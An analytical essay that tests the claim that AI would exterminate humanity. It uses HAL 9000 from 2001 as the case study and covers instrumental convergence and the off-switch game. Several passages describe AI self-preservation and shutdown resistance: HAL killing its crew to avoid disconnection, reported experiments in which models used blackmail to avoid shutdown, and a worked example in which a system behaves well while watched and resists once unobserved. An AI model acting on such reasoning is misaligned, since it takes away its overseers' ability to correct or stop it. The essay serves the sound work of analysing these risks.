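# Would an AI wipe out humanity to protect itself or to remove inefficiency? Judging the claim, with HAL 9000 as the test case

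## What the claim says and how to test it

The claim that artificial intelligence (AI) would wipe out humanity is part of the debate on existential risk, the risk of events that would kill every human being or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The usual argument is that a sufficiently capable AI system would have a goal, people would stand in the way of it, and so the system would kill them, either to stop them from switching it off or because it could make better use of the resources they live on. People who make this argument often point to HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills all but one of its crew in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Stone (2025), in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, credits HAL with planting the idea that machines would one day become too intelligent for people to control.

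The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a short version of the argument in Oxford University Press's 2014 interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*. He imagined a very capable system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might eliminate people because they could switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips. It might also eliminate them to use the atoms in their bodies as raw material. Bostrom gave these two reasons together, as do most people who repeat the argument, but they are different claims and need different evidence. People usually make a third claim alongside them.

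### Three claims in one

In the first version, an AI system kills people so that they cannot switch it off. People could also threaten it in other ways. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have built one such system could build another, which might be a serious rival. The system need not hate people to harm them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that harming people could be useful to a system simply because they threaten its objectives or compete with it for power and resources.

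In the second version, which is about efficiency, an AI system kills people because their land, their energy or the matter in their bodies would do more for its goal if they were gone. A farmer who shoots pigeons on a newly sown field has the same kind of reason, since he wants to save the seed and has nothing to fear from the birds.

In the third version, people die as a side effect of what the system does, much as ants die when a builder pours the foundations of a house. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die in the process. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) made much the same argument earlier in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice". They argued that human survival needs scarce resources,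 and that a system that harvested all available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for its own purposes would probably leave people too little to live on. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares now call this the most likely outcome of a rush to build smarter-than-human AI, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The efficiency version and the side-effect version are hard to tell apart, but one way to do it is to ask what the system would do about survivors. If it kills people because they are a threat, a few hundred engineers in a bunker may still be one, so it has a reason to look for them. If it kills people to use their land, that reason ends once the land is clear. A system that kills as a side effect has no reason to hunt survivors or protect them, and anyone who survived its activities could go on living.

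Popular accounts of HAL shift between versions of the claim. BGR's *The '60s Vision Of AI Vs. The Reality In 2026* first says that HAL attacks the astronauts as a threat to the mission and to itself, then a paragraph later that HAL decided human life was in the way. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* distinguishes HAL, which kills to preserve its mission, from Skynet, the military computer of the *Terminator* films, which kills to preserve itself. The same deaths can therefore illustrate more than one claim. They are also fictional, and in the Oxford University Press interview Bostrom warned of a "good-story bias": films explore only entertaining scenarios, which may overlap very little with the probable ones.

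Sceptics also often answer only one version of the claim. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* objects that the fear of a survival drive treats AI systems too much like evolved organisms. If so, the shutdown version is weaker, but the side-effect version is largely unaffected, since a system could ruin the climate without caring whether it survives. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* argues that AI does best in the cold vacuum of space and has no reason to compete for the Earth. This addresses competition for land and energy, but a system with all of space to expand into might still try to prevent its shutdown.

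### The terms

A *final goal* is something a system pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues only because it helps with a final goal. If a woman saves money to visit her sister in Canada, the visit is her final goal and saving is an instrumental one, so she can stop saving if her sister moves in next door. For Bostrom's paperclip system, making paperclips is the final goal and staying switched on is instrumental. *Self-preservation* here means acting to stay in operation, whether the system values that for its own sake or only as a means.

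*Expected utility* is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all the outcomes. A stallholder might earn £200 from ice cream on a sunny day and £20 on a wet one. With a 70% chance of sun, ice cream brings in an average of 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 20 = £146. If soup brings in £100 whatever the weather, ice cream is the better choice for someone who cares only about average takings. A system that chose this way would kill people if that gave a higher expected utility than sparing them. Future systems may not choose this way, and Carlsmith tried to build his argument without assuming that they maximise anything.

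An AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that go against what its developers intended. Similarly, a call-centre worker whose bonus depends on the number of calls he takes may pursue the wrong goal and hang up on difficult customers, without wishing anyone harm.

*Superintelligence* means a system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. A chess program on a phone already beats any grandmaster, but only at chess. A superintelligence would have a lead that large in science, engineering, persuasion and military planning all at once. The extinction claim is about systems roughly like this, or at least well beyond today's. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), this year's International AI Safety Report found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding what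 they do and resisting shutdown. Axios adds, however, that some AI agents have recently acted on their own in malicious ways.

*Takeover* means that misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over what happens on Earth. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, does not count power that AI systems gain through deals with people that they largely honour. By this definition, a night manager takes over a shop by changing the locks and the bank passwords, but not by buying it from the owner.

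A takeover could lead to *extinction*, the death of every human being, or *disempowerment*, in which people survive but no longer decide what happens to them. The difference matters when reading estimates because many concern "existential catastrophe", which can include both. Carlsmith's argument ends in permanent disempowerment, which he thinks would very probably be a catastrophe even if nobody died.

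### Five questions

The first question, which HAL brings to mind, is whether the system would protect itself. Evidence that it would could be a sound argument that most goals give a system a reason to keep running, or experiments in which an AI system interferes with attempts to switch it off (*shutdown resistance*) and a misread instruction cannot explain the behavior. The typical mistake is to treat shutdown resistance as proof that the system would kill everyone. Stone reports experiments in which models resorted to blackmail and worse to avoid a shutdown, but adds that these don't prove AI will one day try to wipe out humanity. Self-preservation can even be a reason not to kill. A post from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues that a system might doom itself if it killed everyone before acquiring the skills it needs from people.

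The next question is whether people would be in the system's way. The evidence has to show that a particular goal conflicts with people staying alive, because they are able and willing to stop the system, they use something it needs, or its activity would destroy what they depend on. Such a conflict doesn't require malice, as with the pigeons on the sown field, which were in the way of a man who had nothing against them. People who find the whole idea silly often miss this and conclude from the absence of malice that there is no conflict.

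If people are in the system's way, whether sparing them is worthwhile to it depends on how much it would have to give up to keep them alive and how much it values doing so. Evidence about only one of these is not enough to tell. The argument from the vastness of space, for instance, shows at most that the system would have to give up little, and a system that places no value on keeping people alive would not give up even that.

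The claim also requires that an AI be able to kill everyone. Evidence for this must identify specific methods and follow their effects through to the last survivors in remote places. A researcher at RAND, an American policy institute, described in Scientific American how he and his colleagues studied this question. They set motive aside and "asked only whether it could succeed", and they did not count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society as extinction. They concluded that causing extinction would be very hard but not quite impossible. The most common error here is to treat a disaster that kills billions as if it had killed everyone, which can greatly exaggerate the danger.

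The last question is how the answers combine. Answering it requires a probability for each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and a list of the other ways to reach the same result. It is a mistake to judge each step in isolation and then multiply the probabilities.

### Why the steps need separate answers

A story in which every step sounds plausible tends to sound plausible as a whole, and that impression is unreliable. Give each of the first four steps a 50% chance of turning out the way extinction requires: the system protects itself, people are in its way, sparing them is not worth the cost, and it is able to kill everyone. The chance of all four is

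0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625,

or about 6%. Somebody who thought each step a coin toss and came away believing the conclusion was also a coin toss would be wrong by a factor of eight. Separate answers also show where two people disagree. One may doubt the motive and the other the means, and a single overall figure hides that.

Carlsmith worked this way with six premises, covering the period to 2070. He gave 65% to powerful, strategically aware systems becoming feasible, 80% to strong incentives to build them, and 40% to safe ones being much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. He gave 65% to some of the unsafe systems seeking power in very damaging ways, 40% to this growing into the disempowerment of nearly everyone, and 95% to that being an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5%, and he raised his estimate to over 10% a year later. The result depends heavily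 on the inputs, ranging from about 1% to about 40% when he used low or high values for every premise.

Multiplying the figures gives the right answer only if each one is conditional, meaning that it assumes all the earlier steps have happened. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts how the statistician Nate Silver, in August 2015, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination because he had to pass six stages, with at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%. A candidate who has come that far is probably stronger than anyone thought at the start, so the figures for the later stages should have been higher.

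The same can happen with AI, and the effect can be large. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, AI systems are powerful and hard to control, and each of the four steps has a 90% chance. In the other, they are modest and manageable, and each step has a 10% chance. Someone who judges each step separately will give it 50% and multiply to get 6%. The true figure is 0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴, or about 33%. Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the same result. The first step has a 50% chance, and the second, third and fourth have chances of 82%, 89% and 90%, each given all the steps before it.

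Eli Lifland, a forecaster, raises a different objection in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argues that listing everything that must go wrong pulls estimates down, and that one could equally ask what must go right to make catastrophe extremely unlikely. If safety needed four things to go right, each with a 50% chance, the chance of safety would be about 6%. The multiplication is still valid, but someone has to check whether every item on the list is necessary.

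Some routes to extinction do not follow the four-step chain above, which fits the shutdown version. A system that wants land or energy need not care about its own survival first, so its route skips the first step and, at 50% for each of the other three, has a 12.5% chance. Adding this to the 6.25% for the four-step chain gives 18.75%, but that double-counts the cases in which the system has both motives. If the motives are independent and the last two steps are the same for both, the overlap is about 3% and the total about 16%. Redwood Research deals with overlap by applying its chance of extinction from the takeover itself only to cases in which the later growth of AI-run industry does not kill everyone. It also includes a route that the usual claim leaves out, in which an AI system wants people dead as an end in itself.

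Adding up the probabilities of different routes to an outcome can also mislead. In *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, the pseudonymous writer TFD points out that probabilities add up only when the routes exclude one another. Five routes at 30% each, for example, would come to 150%. TFD also points out that slightly generous figures for a long list of routes can make almost anything look likely.

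## What HAL does in 2001 and why

*2001: A Space Odyssey* is both a film and a novel, released in 1968. Kubrick and the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke developed the story together, but the two versions differ on how HAL kills the crew and why. In an interview for Gelmis's *The Film Director as Superstar*, Kubrick explained how the versions came to differ. He and Clarke began with a 130-page prose treatment, which changed as it became a screenplay and again during filming. Clarke then wrote the novel from all this material and his impression of some of the footage.

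### What happens on the ship

HAL runs the spaceship *Discovery*, which is traveling to Jupiter in the film and to Saturn in the novel. Two astronauts, David Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three others are in hibernation. Bowman and Poole don't know the real purpose of the trip, which is to investigate a radio signal from an alien object found on the Moon. HAL knows the purpose and has orders not to tell them.

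The trouble starts when HAL reports that the AE-35 unit, a part that keeps the ship's antenna pointing at Earth, is about to fail. The astronauts remove the unit, test it and find nothing wrong.

In the film, Bowman and Poole decide to put the unit back and see whether it fails. If it doesn't, HAL has made a mistake and they may have to disconnect HAL. They discuss this inside a pod, a small craft for work outside the ship, after HAL doesn't respond to an order they give from there. HAL can't hear them, but it reads their lips through the window. When Poole goes out to put the unit back, HAL kills him with a pod. Bowman takes another pod to fetch him. While he is away, HAL turns off the life support of the three sleeping astronauts, and when he returns, it won't let him in. HAL tells him, "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize ..." Bowman has left his helmet behind,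 but he gets in through an emergency airlock.

In Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has no lip-reading or locked door, Mission Control is the first to suggest disconnecting HAL. Its two computers of the same model both conclude that HAL has made an error, so Mission Control warns the astronauts that they may have to disconnect HAL temporarily while engineers analyse its program. HAL then predicts a second failure. The chief programmer appears on screen to order the disconnection, but as he starts giving instructions, the antenna swings away from Earth and cuts him off. HAL tells the astronauts that it hopes this has restored their confidence in it.

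Poole goes out to deal with the fault, and HAL drives a pod into him. Bowman can't be sure this was deliberate, but he decides to wake all three sleepers. HAL objects that Bowman needs only one replacement, then that he may not need any, and finally claims command under a rule for when the crew are dead or incapacitated. It gives way when Bowman threatens to disconnect it. Soon afterwards, as the first sleeper begins to revive, HAL opens both sets of airlock doors, which lets the ship's air out into space and kills the three sleepers. Bowman survives by reaching an emergency shelter with its own oxygen and a spacesuit.

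By the end of both versions, HAL has killed four of the five people on board. Bowman, the survivor, goes into the room that holds HAL's memory and pulls out the modules one at a time. HAL pleads with him, loses its faculties and sings "Daisy Bell", a song it learned early in its existence.

### Why HAL does it

The film leaves the motive open. At the locked door HAL gives the mission as its reason, and during the disconnection it says that it is afraid. Shortly before reporting the fault, it tells Bowman that it can't shake off the suspicion that something is very odd about the mission. A viewer who later learns of the secret may take this as a sign of strain, or as an attempt to find out how much Bowman knows. Kubrick refused to give his own interpretation when Playboy (1968) asked for it, and he told Gelmis that ambiguity was valuable because it let viewers fill in the experience for themselves.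 John Trafton, who teaches film at Seattle University, told The Christian Science Monitor for the film's fiftieth anniversary that HAL is only a glowing eye, and that viewers project their own fears and emotions onto it.

Kubrick told Gelmis that HAL had "an acute emotional crisis" because it could not accept evidence that it was fallible. He thought that a computer more intelligent than people and able to learn from experience would inevitably develop emotions such as fear and envy, and could therefore have a nervous breakdown. In an April 1968 interview with the New York Times, Kloman's *In 2001, Will Love Be a Seven-letter Word?*, he attributed the idea to leading computer experts and suggested that emotions might be a useful short cut to forming attitudes. On this account, HAL harms the crew rather than admit a mistake, and neither secret orders nor a wish to survive is needed to explain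 what it does.

Clarke's novel is much more explicit, and explains HAL's reasons in a short chapter. HAL exists only to carry out its program. The mission's planners have ordered it to hide the truth from the two men it works with every day, and this gives it a feeling that Clarke compares to guilt. The strain leads it to make mistakes, which it would deny, and to attack the radio link through which Earth monitors its performance. But Clarke calls this a relatively minor problem, which HAL might have coped with as most people cope with their neuroses. HAL turns to killing because it is threatened with disconnection. It has never slept, so it doesn't know that it could wake up again, and it sees disconnection as "the equivalent of Death". It decides to protect itself and then continue the mission alone, as its emergency orders allow.

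The conflict over the secret therefore leads to murder only indirectly. It causes HAL's mistakes, the mistakes cause the threat of disconnection, and HAL kills because of the threat. If the astronauts had kept HAL running despite the mistakes, they might have reached Saturn alive.

The simplest reading of the novel is that HAL has come to fear death for its own sake and finds reasons to suit that fear. Clarke says that the program is HAL's only reason for existing, which suggests that survival is only a means to completing the mission. But the mission doesn't depend on HAL, because Mission Control has told the crew that it can run the ship satisfactorily from Earth at this stage. The mission depends much more on the three sleepers, who have trained for the meeting with the aliens and whom Clarke describes as the ship's real payload. A computer that cared only about the mission would have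 had good reason to keep them alive, although HAL says that it can handle all the mission's requirements by itself and may believe this.

In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, an essay from the 1990s that MIT Press republished in 2020, the philosopher Daniel Dennett considered whether a court should convict HAL of murder. He went through the usual excuses of insanity, brainwashing and duress, and thought duress might work. Bowman puts the modules where HAL can't reach them but doesn't destroy them, so in Dennett's view he commits assault rather than murder. But if nobody has taught HAL that it could be woken later, its ignorance may be excusable and its violence a kind of self-defence. Dennett also offered a second defence: if HAL believed that its disconnection would put the whole mission at risk, it faced the same dilemma as a person who thinks their life's work matters more than anything else.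 Survival is a final goal in the first defence and an instrumental one in the second, and Dennett did not choose between them.

Clarke changed the explanation in his sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), in which HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, restarts the computer and finds out what went wrong. According to a 2026 article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, he finds that HAL's basic purpose was to process information "without distortion or concealment", but its secret orders required concealment. HAL became psychotic and concluded that if the crew were dead, it would no longer have to lie to them. In this version, HAL has a reason to kill the crew even without a threat of disconnection. This explanation fits the first novel badly, because the three sleepers already knew the secret and HAL had no need to lie to them.

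The 1984 film of the sequel keeps the contradictory orders in the story. A University of Southern California page on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) quotes Chandra's diagnosis that HAL "was told to lie by people who find it easy to lie" and became paranoid because it didn't know how to lie.

In the sequel, HAL accepts permanent destruction to save a crew, although it earlier killed four people to avoid a temporary disconnection. To escape a disaster near Jupiter, the new crew must leave *Discovery* behind with HAL aboard. In the film, they lie to HAL about this at first because they expect it to refuse to fire the engines if it knows it won't survive. Chandra eventually tells it the truth, and HAL fires the engines anyway. In the novel, HAL knows from the outset and still cooperates. The sequel suggests that honesty explains the change in HAL's behavior, but Clarke may simply have wanted to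 redeem the character.

### How well HAL fits the claim

The table below sets each of HAL's possible motives against the shutdown, efficiency and side-effect versions of the claim.

| HAL's possible motive | Evidence in the story | Fit with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| To survive | The novel equates disconnection with death; in the film HAL kills after learning of the plan | Fits the shutdown version, on the scale of one ship |
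| To complete the mission | HAL's words at the locked door; its decision in the novel to carry on alone | Fits the shutdown version, with survival as an instrumental goal |
| To stop having to lie | HAL's breakdown in the first novel; Chandra's findings in the sequel | Poor, because it depends on one unusual set of orders |
| To avoid admitting a mistake | HAL's insistence that it cannot err; Kubrick's remark to Gelmis | Poor, because the threat is to its pride |
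| To save resources | None | None |

HAL supports only the shutdown version of the claim, and only in part. It tries to kill the people who could reach its memory modules or might soon be able to. The order to disconnect it came from Earth, but HAL doesn't try to harm anyone there. It only cuts the radio link, which is enough because *Discovery* is hundreds of millions of miles from home. A computer on Earth might face far more people who could shut it down, but someone who uses HAL to argue that an AI would wipe out humanity still has to explain why a reason to kill five people with access to the switch would also be a reason to kill billions without it.

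Nothing in the story supports the efficiency version. Clarke has Bowman reflect that, with Poole dead and half the voyage over, supplies won't be a major problem even if he wakes all three sleepers. HAL never mentions supplies when it argues against waking them. It then vents most of the ship's air to kill them, a very wasteful method. The deaths don't illustrate the side-effect version either, because HAL intends all of them.

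HAL also fails. According to the Mondaq article, people who quote the line about the pod bay doors forget that Bowman wins. HAL controls the doors, the air and the radio, and the two men who are awake trust it, yet one of them still manages to disconnect it. This is weak evidence about a superintelligence, which would presumably plan better, but it makes HAL an odd example for anyone arguing that people would have no chance.

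### Three recent readings

Modern writers use HAL to make different points about AI. In a January 2026 essay for RealClearMarkets, the journalist Michael Fumento treats HAL as an optimizer, a system that looks for the actions that best achieve its goal. In his reading, the crew threatened the mission, so HAL removed them without malice, as it would any other obstacle. This fits HAL's line at the locked door and the novel's remark that HAL acts without rancor.

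This explanation doesn't account for how the crew came to threaten the mission. Nobody was thinking of disconnecting HAL until it reported a fault that didn't exist, and a good optimizer wouldn't have drawn attention to itself that way. HAL may have wanted an excuse to break contact with Earth, and in the novel it does attack the radio link, but Clarke presents this as something HAL couldn't admit even to itself, which sounds like a breakdown, not a plan. The deaths of the specially trained sleepers are also hard to reconcile with careful pursuit of the mission. Fumento himself says that he isn't predicting extinction and sees no obvious benefit to an AI system in exterminating people. He describes a HAL that removes those who interfere with it, which may be a serious danger but isn't the end of humanity.

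The Mondaq article blames HAL's instructions, arguing that "HAL was badly drafted", and compares the story to a legal case about a failure to disclose. It proposes that developers publish the principles that bind each model, in order of priority, and that the law forbid secret orders that conflict with them. This diagnosis is hard to fault for the sequel, where Chandra reaches much the same one. It is less complete for the first novel, where HAL might have lived with the bad instructions if nobody had threatened to disconnect it. Better drafting would have prevented the first mistake, and so probably the deaths. But HAL would still have been willing to kill to stay switched on, and some other fault could have led the crew to threaten disconnection.

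The Brookings article seems to draw the opposite lesson to Fumento's. It argues that the most dangerous AI is one that obeys too well, like a genie that grants a wish exactly as spoken, and that HAL killed because it followed the logic of its mission. There is some support for this reading, since HAL does have orders to continue the mission if the crew can't, and in the novel it quotes a rule to justify taking command.

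But HAL invokes the rule falsely, since Bowman is neither dead nor incapacitated. It also cuts off an order from Mission Control, argues with its captain and refuses several direct commands, until Bowman starts to think of mutiny. HAL disobeys these orders to follow the ones that let it stay switched on. Brookings' contrast between HAL and Skynet therefore fits HAL's line in the film but not the novel, where HAL kills because it is afraid to die.

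Each of the three readings uses some of the evidence and ignores the rest. This is partly because the film and the two novels differ, so a writer who wants HAL to be a cold optimizer, a victim of bad management or an over-obedient servant can find support for it.

### What a story can show

HAL's story shows that a machine could conceivably kill people without malice. HAL has been pleasant company for months, has no grudge against the crew, and wants the mission to succeed, yet it kills crew members. A reader of the novel can follow each step from its orders to the open airlock. The story doesn't show that a real machine would be likely to take those steps, because the writer decided what happens.

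In the earliest draft of 2001, the computer that became HAL was a roughly humanoid robot named Socrates. Its designer demonstrates it to a visiting official by asking it to turn off the oxygen to two hibernating men, Kaminski and Whitehead. Socrates refuses, citing the First Law of Robotics, a rule from Isaac Asimov's stories that forbids robots to harm people. In the finished novel, HAL's victims include astronauts with the same two surnames.

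In a later draft, the computer was Athena, which had a female personality. A pod hits the antenna and tears it loose, killing an astronaut, and a second man dies after the ship revives him. Athena says it will be necessary to replace him "with a spare unit". When Bowman wants to retrieve the antenna, Athena refuses to let him out because a directive forbids leaving the ship unattended. He has to modify its program first, while the antenna drifts further away. Athena is callous and far too literal, but it isn't trying to save itself, and it is a better example for Brookings than HAL is.

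Across the drafts, Clarke and Kubrick imagined a machine that refuses to kill, one that obstructs people by following a rule, and one that kills to protect itself. They made these changes to get a better story, not because they had learned anything about real computers that made the third version more probable than the first. Clarke recalls in *The Lost Worlds of 2001*, his account of the drafts, that they needed an audience of about a hundred million people. A computer that refused to turn off the oxygen would have given them less plot. The film scholar Nathan Abrams observes in *What Was HAL?* that Kubrick put more care into HAL's character than into any of the humans, and Kubrick told Gelmis that HAL would obviously have been the best part if it had been a human being.

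The film-makers took expert advice, which might make the story better evidence than most. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky was an adviser on the set. Kubrick told Charlie Kohler of the magazine *EYE* that the one real question about the film's technology was the "ultra-intelligent machine", and that he had found general agreement about it among computer experts. The phrase recalls a 1965 paper on the first "ultraintelligent machine" by the British mathematician I. J. Good, whom writers on the film often list as another adviser. According to the technology writer Simson Garfinkel, Clarke and Kubrick tried to make HAL as advanced as they thought a computer could be by 2001.

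But this advice was mainly about what computers would be able to do, and experts at the time were badly overconfident even about that. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man could do. Nobody in the 1960s had a machine they could test to see whether it would resist being shut down.

A small calculation shows how little the film should change anyone's mind. Suppose that a woman gives a 10% chance to the idea that a machine like HAL would kill to avoid disconnection, and then watches *2001*. If film-makers in search of a large audience would write a murderous computer 90% of the time whether or not the idea is true, her estimate afterwards should be

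(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.1,

which is where she started. Perhaps the expert advice made some difference, so that they would have written it 90% of the time if the idea were true and 80% if it were false. Her estimate then rises to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.72), or about 11%. If she found the film so vivid that she left the cinema at 50%, nearly all of the increase came from Kubrick's skill as a director.

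## Whether a system with a goal would protect itself

In Clarke's novel, HAL fears death, a human emotion that Clarke gave to a machine. The usual argument about real AI systems doesn't depend on that emotion. A system with almost any goal would have a reason to stay switched on, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. The AI researcher Stuart Russell summed this up as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead". The philosopher Maarten Boudry rejects the argument, though he concedes in Human Progress that the line is catchy.

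### Omohundro's chess robot

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) made the argument well known. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, deliberately chose a harmless example, a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as it can against good players. Nobody gave the robot a wish to live, but it can't play chess while it is off, so being unplugged would be very bad for its only goal. If it can foresee being unplugged and do something about it, it has a reason to act.

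Omohundro presented the paper at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he defines an intelligent system as anything that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to accomplish it. He means the argument to apply to any such system, whether it runs on neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

Omohundro calls self-protection a "drive", which he defines in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) as a tendency that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts it. The chess robot has several other drives. It would resist anyone who tried to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. It would try to get more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, and might break into computers or rob banks to do so. It would also try to redesign itself to play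 better.

It would also try to be efficient. A better search algorithm takes the robot some effort once and then saves time in every later game, so it benefits from finding one early. Omohundro expects such systems to make the most of every joule of energy and every atom. People who say that an AI would wipe out humanity to remove inefficiency mean a different kind of efficiency. A robot that finds its moves in half the time is more efficient without making anyone worse off. Problems arise only if it tries to make better use of things that belong to people.

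Omohundro also argued that capable systems will tend to become rational, meaning that they maximise expected utility. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep driving in circles until they ran out of fuel. Competitors can exploit preferences like these, so a system that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove them. This step is weaker than the rest. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent loses little by having some inconsistent beliefs if it doesn't expect to meet anyone who will exploit it. But the case for self-protection doesn't need perfect rationality, because an agent with inconsistent preferences can still have reason to protect itself.

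Some goals give a system no reason to stay on. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, mentions a system whose goal is to turn itself off. He calls such goals perverse and thinks they are irrelevant to most real systems, which people build because they want something done.

### Bostrom's version

Bostrom gave the argument its present name, *instrumental convergence*. He argued that some instrumental goals would help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He combined this with the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If both are right, we cannot count on a very intelligent machine having kind goals, but we may be able to predict some of what it will do without knowing its goals.

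Bostrom's list has five entries: self-preservation, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology, and getting more resources. It overlaps heavily with Omohundro's list. Bostrom disliked the word "drive", though, because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. People fill in their tax returns because failing to would get in the way of other things they want, not because they have a drive to do it.

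Bostrom is also more careful about how far the argument for self-preservation goes. He applies it to agents whose final goals extend some way into the future, and says only that they would care about their survival "to some degree" under a fairly wide range of conditions. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy, as long as something with the same goal carries on. He therefore considers keeping the same goals more fundamental than survival. If the chess robot had ten copies, it would lose little if someone unplugged one, but a great deal if its makers reprogrammed all ten to play checkers.

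Omohundro agrees that losing one copy of a system is less serious when others exist. But he says each copy would still usually try to preserve itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

### When resistance pays

A reason to stay on may still be too weak to act on. Suppose the chess robot expects to win 100 games if it keeps running, but there is a 10% risk that people will shut it down before it plays any of them. If it does nothing, it can expect 0.9 × 100 = 90 wins. If it removes the risk by disabling its off switch, and this takes up time in which it could have won two games, it can expect 98 wins. Resisting gains 10 expected wins and loses 2, so a robot whose only goal is to win games will resist.

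The gain from resisting is the chance of shutdown times the number of games lost to shutdown times the chance that resistance works. A change in any of these can reverse the result, as can a greater loss from resisting.

| Change to the example | Games gained | Games lost | Does resisting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | Yes |
| The risk of shutdown is 1% | 1 | 2 | No |
| Resistance works one time in ten | 1 | 2 | No |
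| Shutdown is a repair that loses only 15 games | 1.5 | 2 | No |
| After a shutdown, a copy would win 95 of the games | 0.5 | 2 | No |
| Resistance takes up the time of 12 games | 10 | 12 | No |

The repair is close to HAL's situation in the novel, where a correct belief about the temporary disconnection might have saved four lives.

Resistance can also make shutdown more likely. Suppose people will certainly scrap the robot if they catch it tampering with the switch. If the chance of getting caught is *c*, the robot can expect 100 × (1 − *c*) − 2 wins from resisting, which is more than 90 only if *c* is below 8%. A weak system may therefore do best by cooperating under close supervision and by resisting once nobody is watching, so good behavior under supervision doesn't rule out a reason to resist.

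But a robot that expects to win a million games would lose 10,000 of them on average to a 1% risk of shutdown, so removing even that small risk would justify thousands of games' worth of effort. A robot that wants only to win the current game could gain at most a tenth of a game by removing a 10% risk. The argument is therefore most worrying for systems with large, long-term goals and hardly applies to systems with small, short-term ones.

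These sums count only games. If the robot also cared about its owner's wishes, and considered defying her as bad as losing 20 games, it would leave the switch alone in every case in the table.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that cares about what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once without asking the person. It can tell her its plan and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

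Suppose the robot thinks that the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If the robot waits, and the person always knows whether the action is good for her, she allows it when it is worth +10 and switches the robot off when it is worth −10. Waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot serves its own goal better by leaving its off switch alone. Its goal is to do what is good for the person, and her decision about whether to switch it off is useful information about that.

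People make mistakes, though. Suppose that she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

This is better than 2 if *e* is below 0.4. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to disable the switch and act.

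The figure of 0.4 is also the robot's own chance of being wrong about the action, because with equal stakes on both sides, a robot inclined to act should wait if and only if the person is less likely than the robot to be mistaken. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, it should wait only if she errs less than 1% of the time.

If the robot is certain, it has nothing to learn from her. Acting is worth 10, and waiting is worth 10 × (1 − *e*), so the robot loses by waiting unless she never makes mistakes, in which case the two are equal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because only the car knows what it should do.

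They also derived a formula for the case in which the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with average μ and variance σ², and the person is more reliable when the stakes are higher. The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is

Δ = σ² × *S* − |μ| × *C*.

Here *S* is how steeply, on average, her willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and *C* is the chance that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first part is the benefit of her knowledge, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the loss her interventions would cause if they came at random. A robot that treats her decision as random counts only the loss.

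The result gives designers a way to give a system a reason to keep its off switch, but the method has limits. A robot that is more uncertain than it should be is less useful, and the researchers found that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also assumed that the robot can learn what the person wants only from her use of the switch. If it has other sources, it may do better to disable the switch, study those sources and then decide for itself. This is a serious problem with a superintelligence, which might know what people want better than they do, or think it does.

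The most important condition is that the robot's goal is to benefit the person. Omohundro's chess robot has the goal of winning at chess, and its owner reaching for the plug gives it no information about how to win. The off-switch game therefore shows how a system with roughly the right goal might tolerate correction, but it offers no protection against a system with the wrong goal.

### Evolution and domestication

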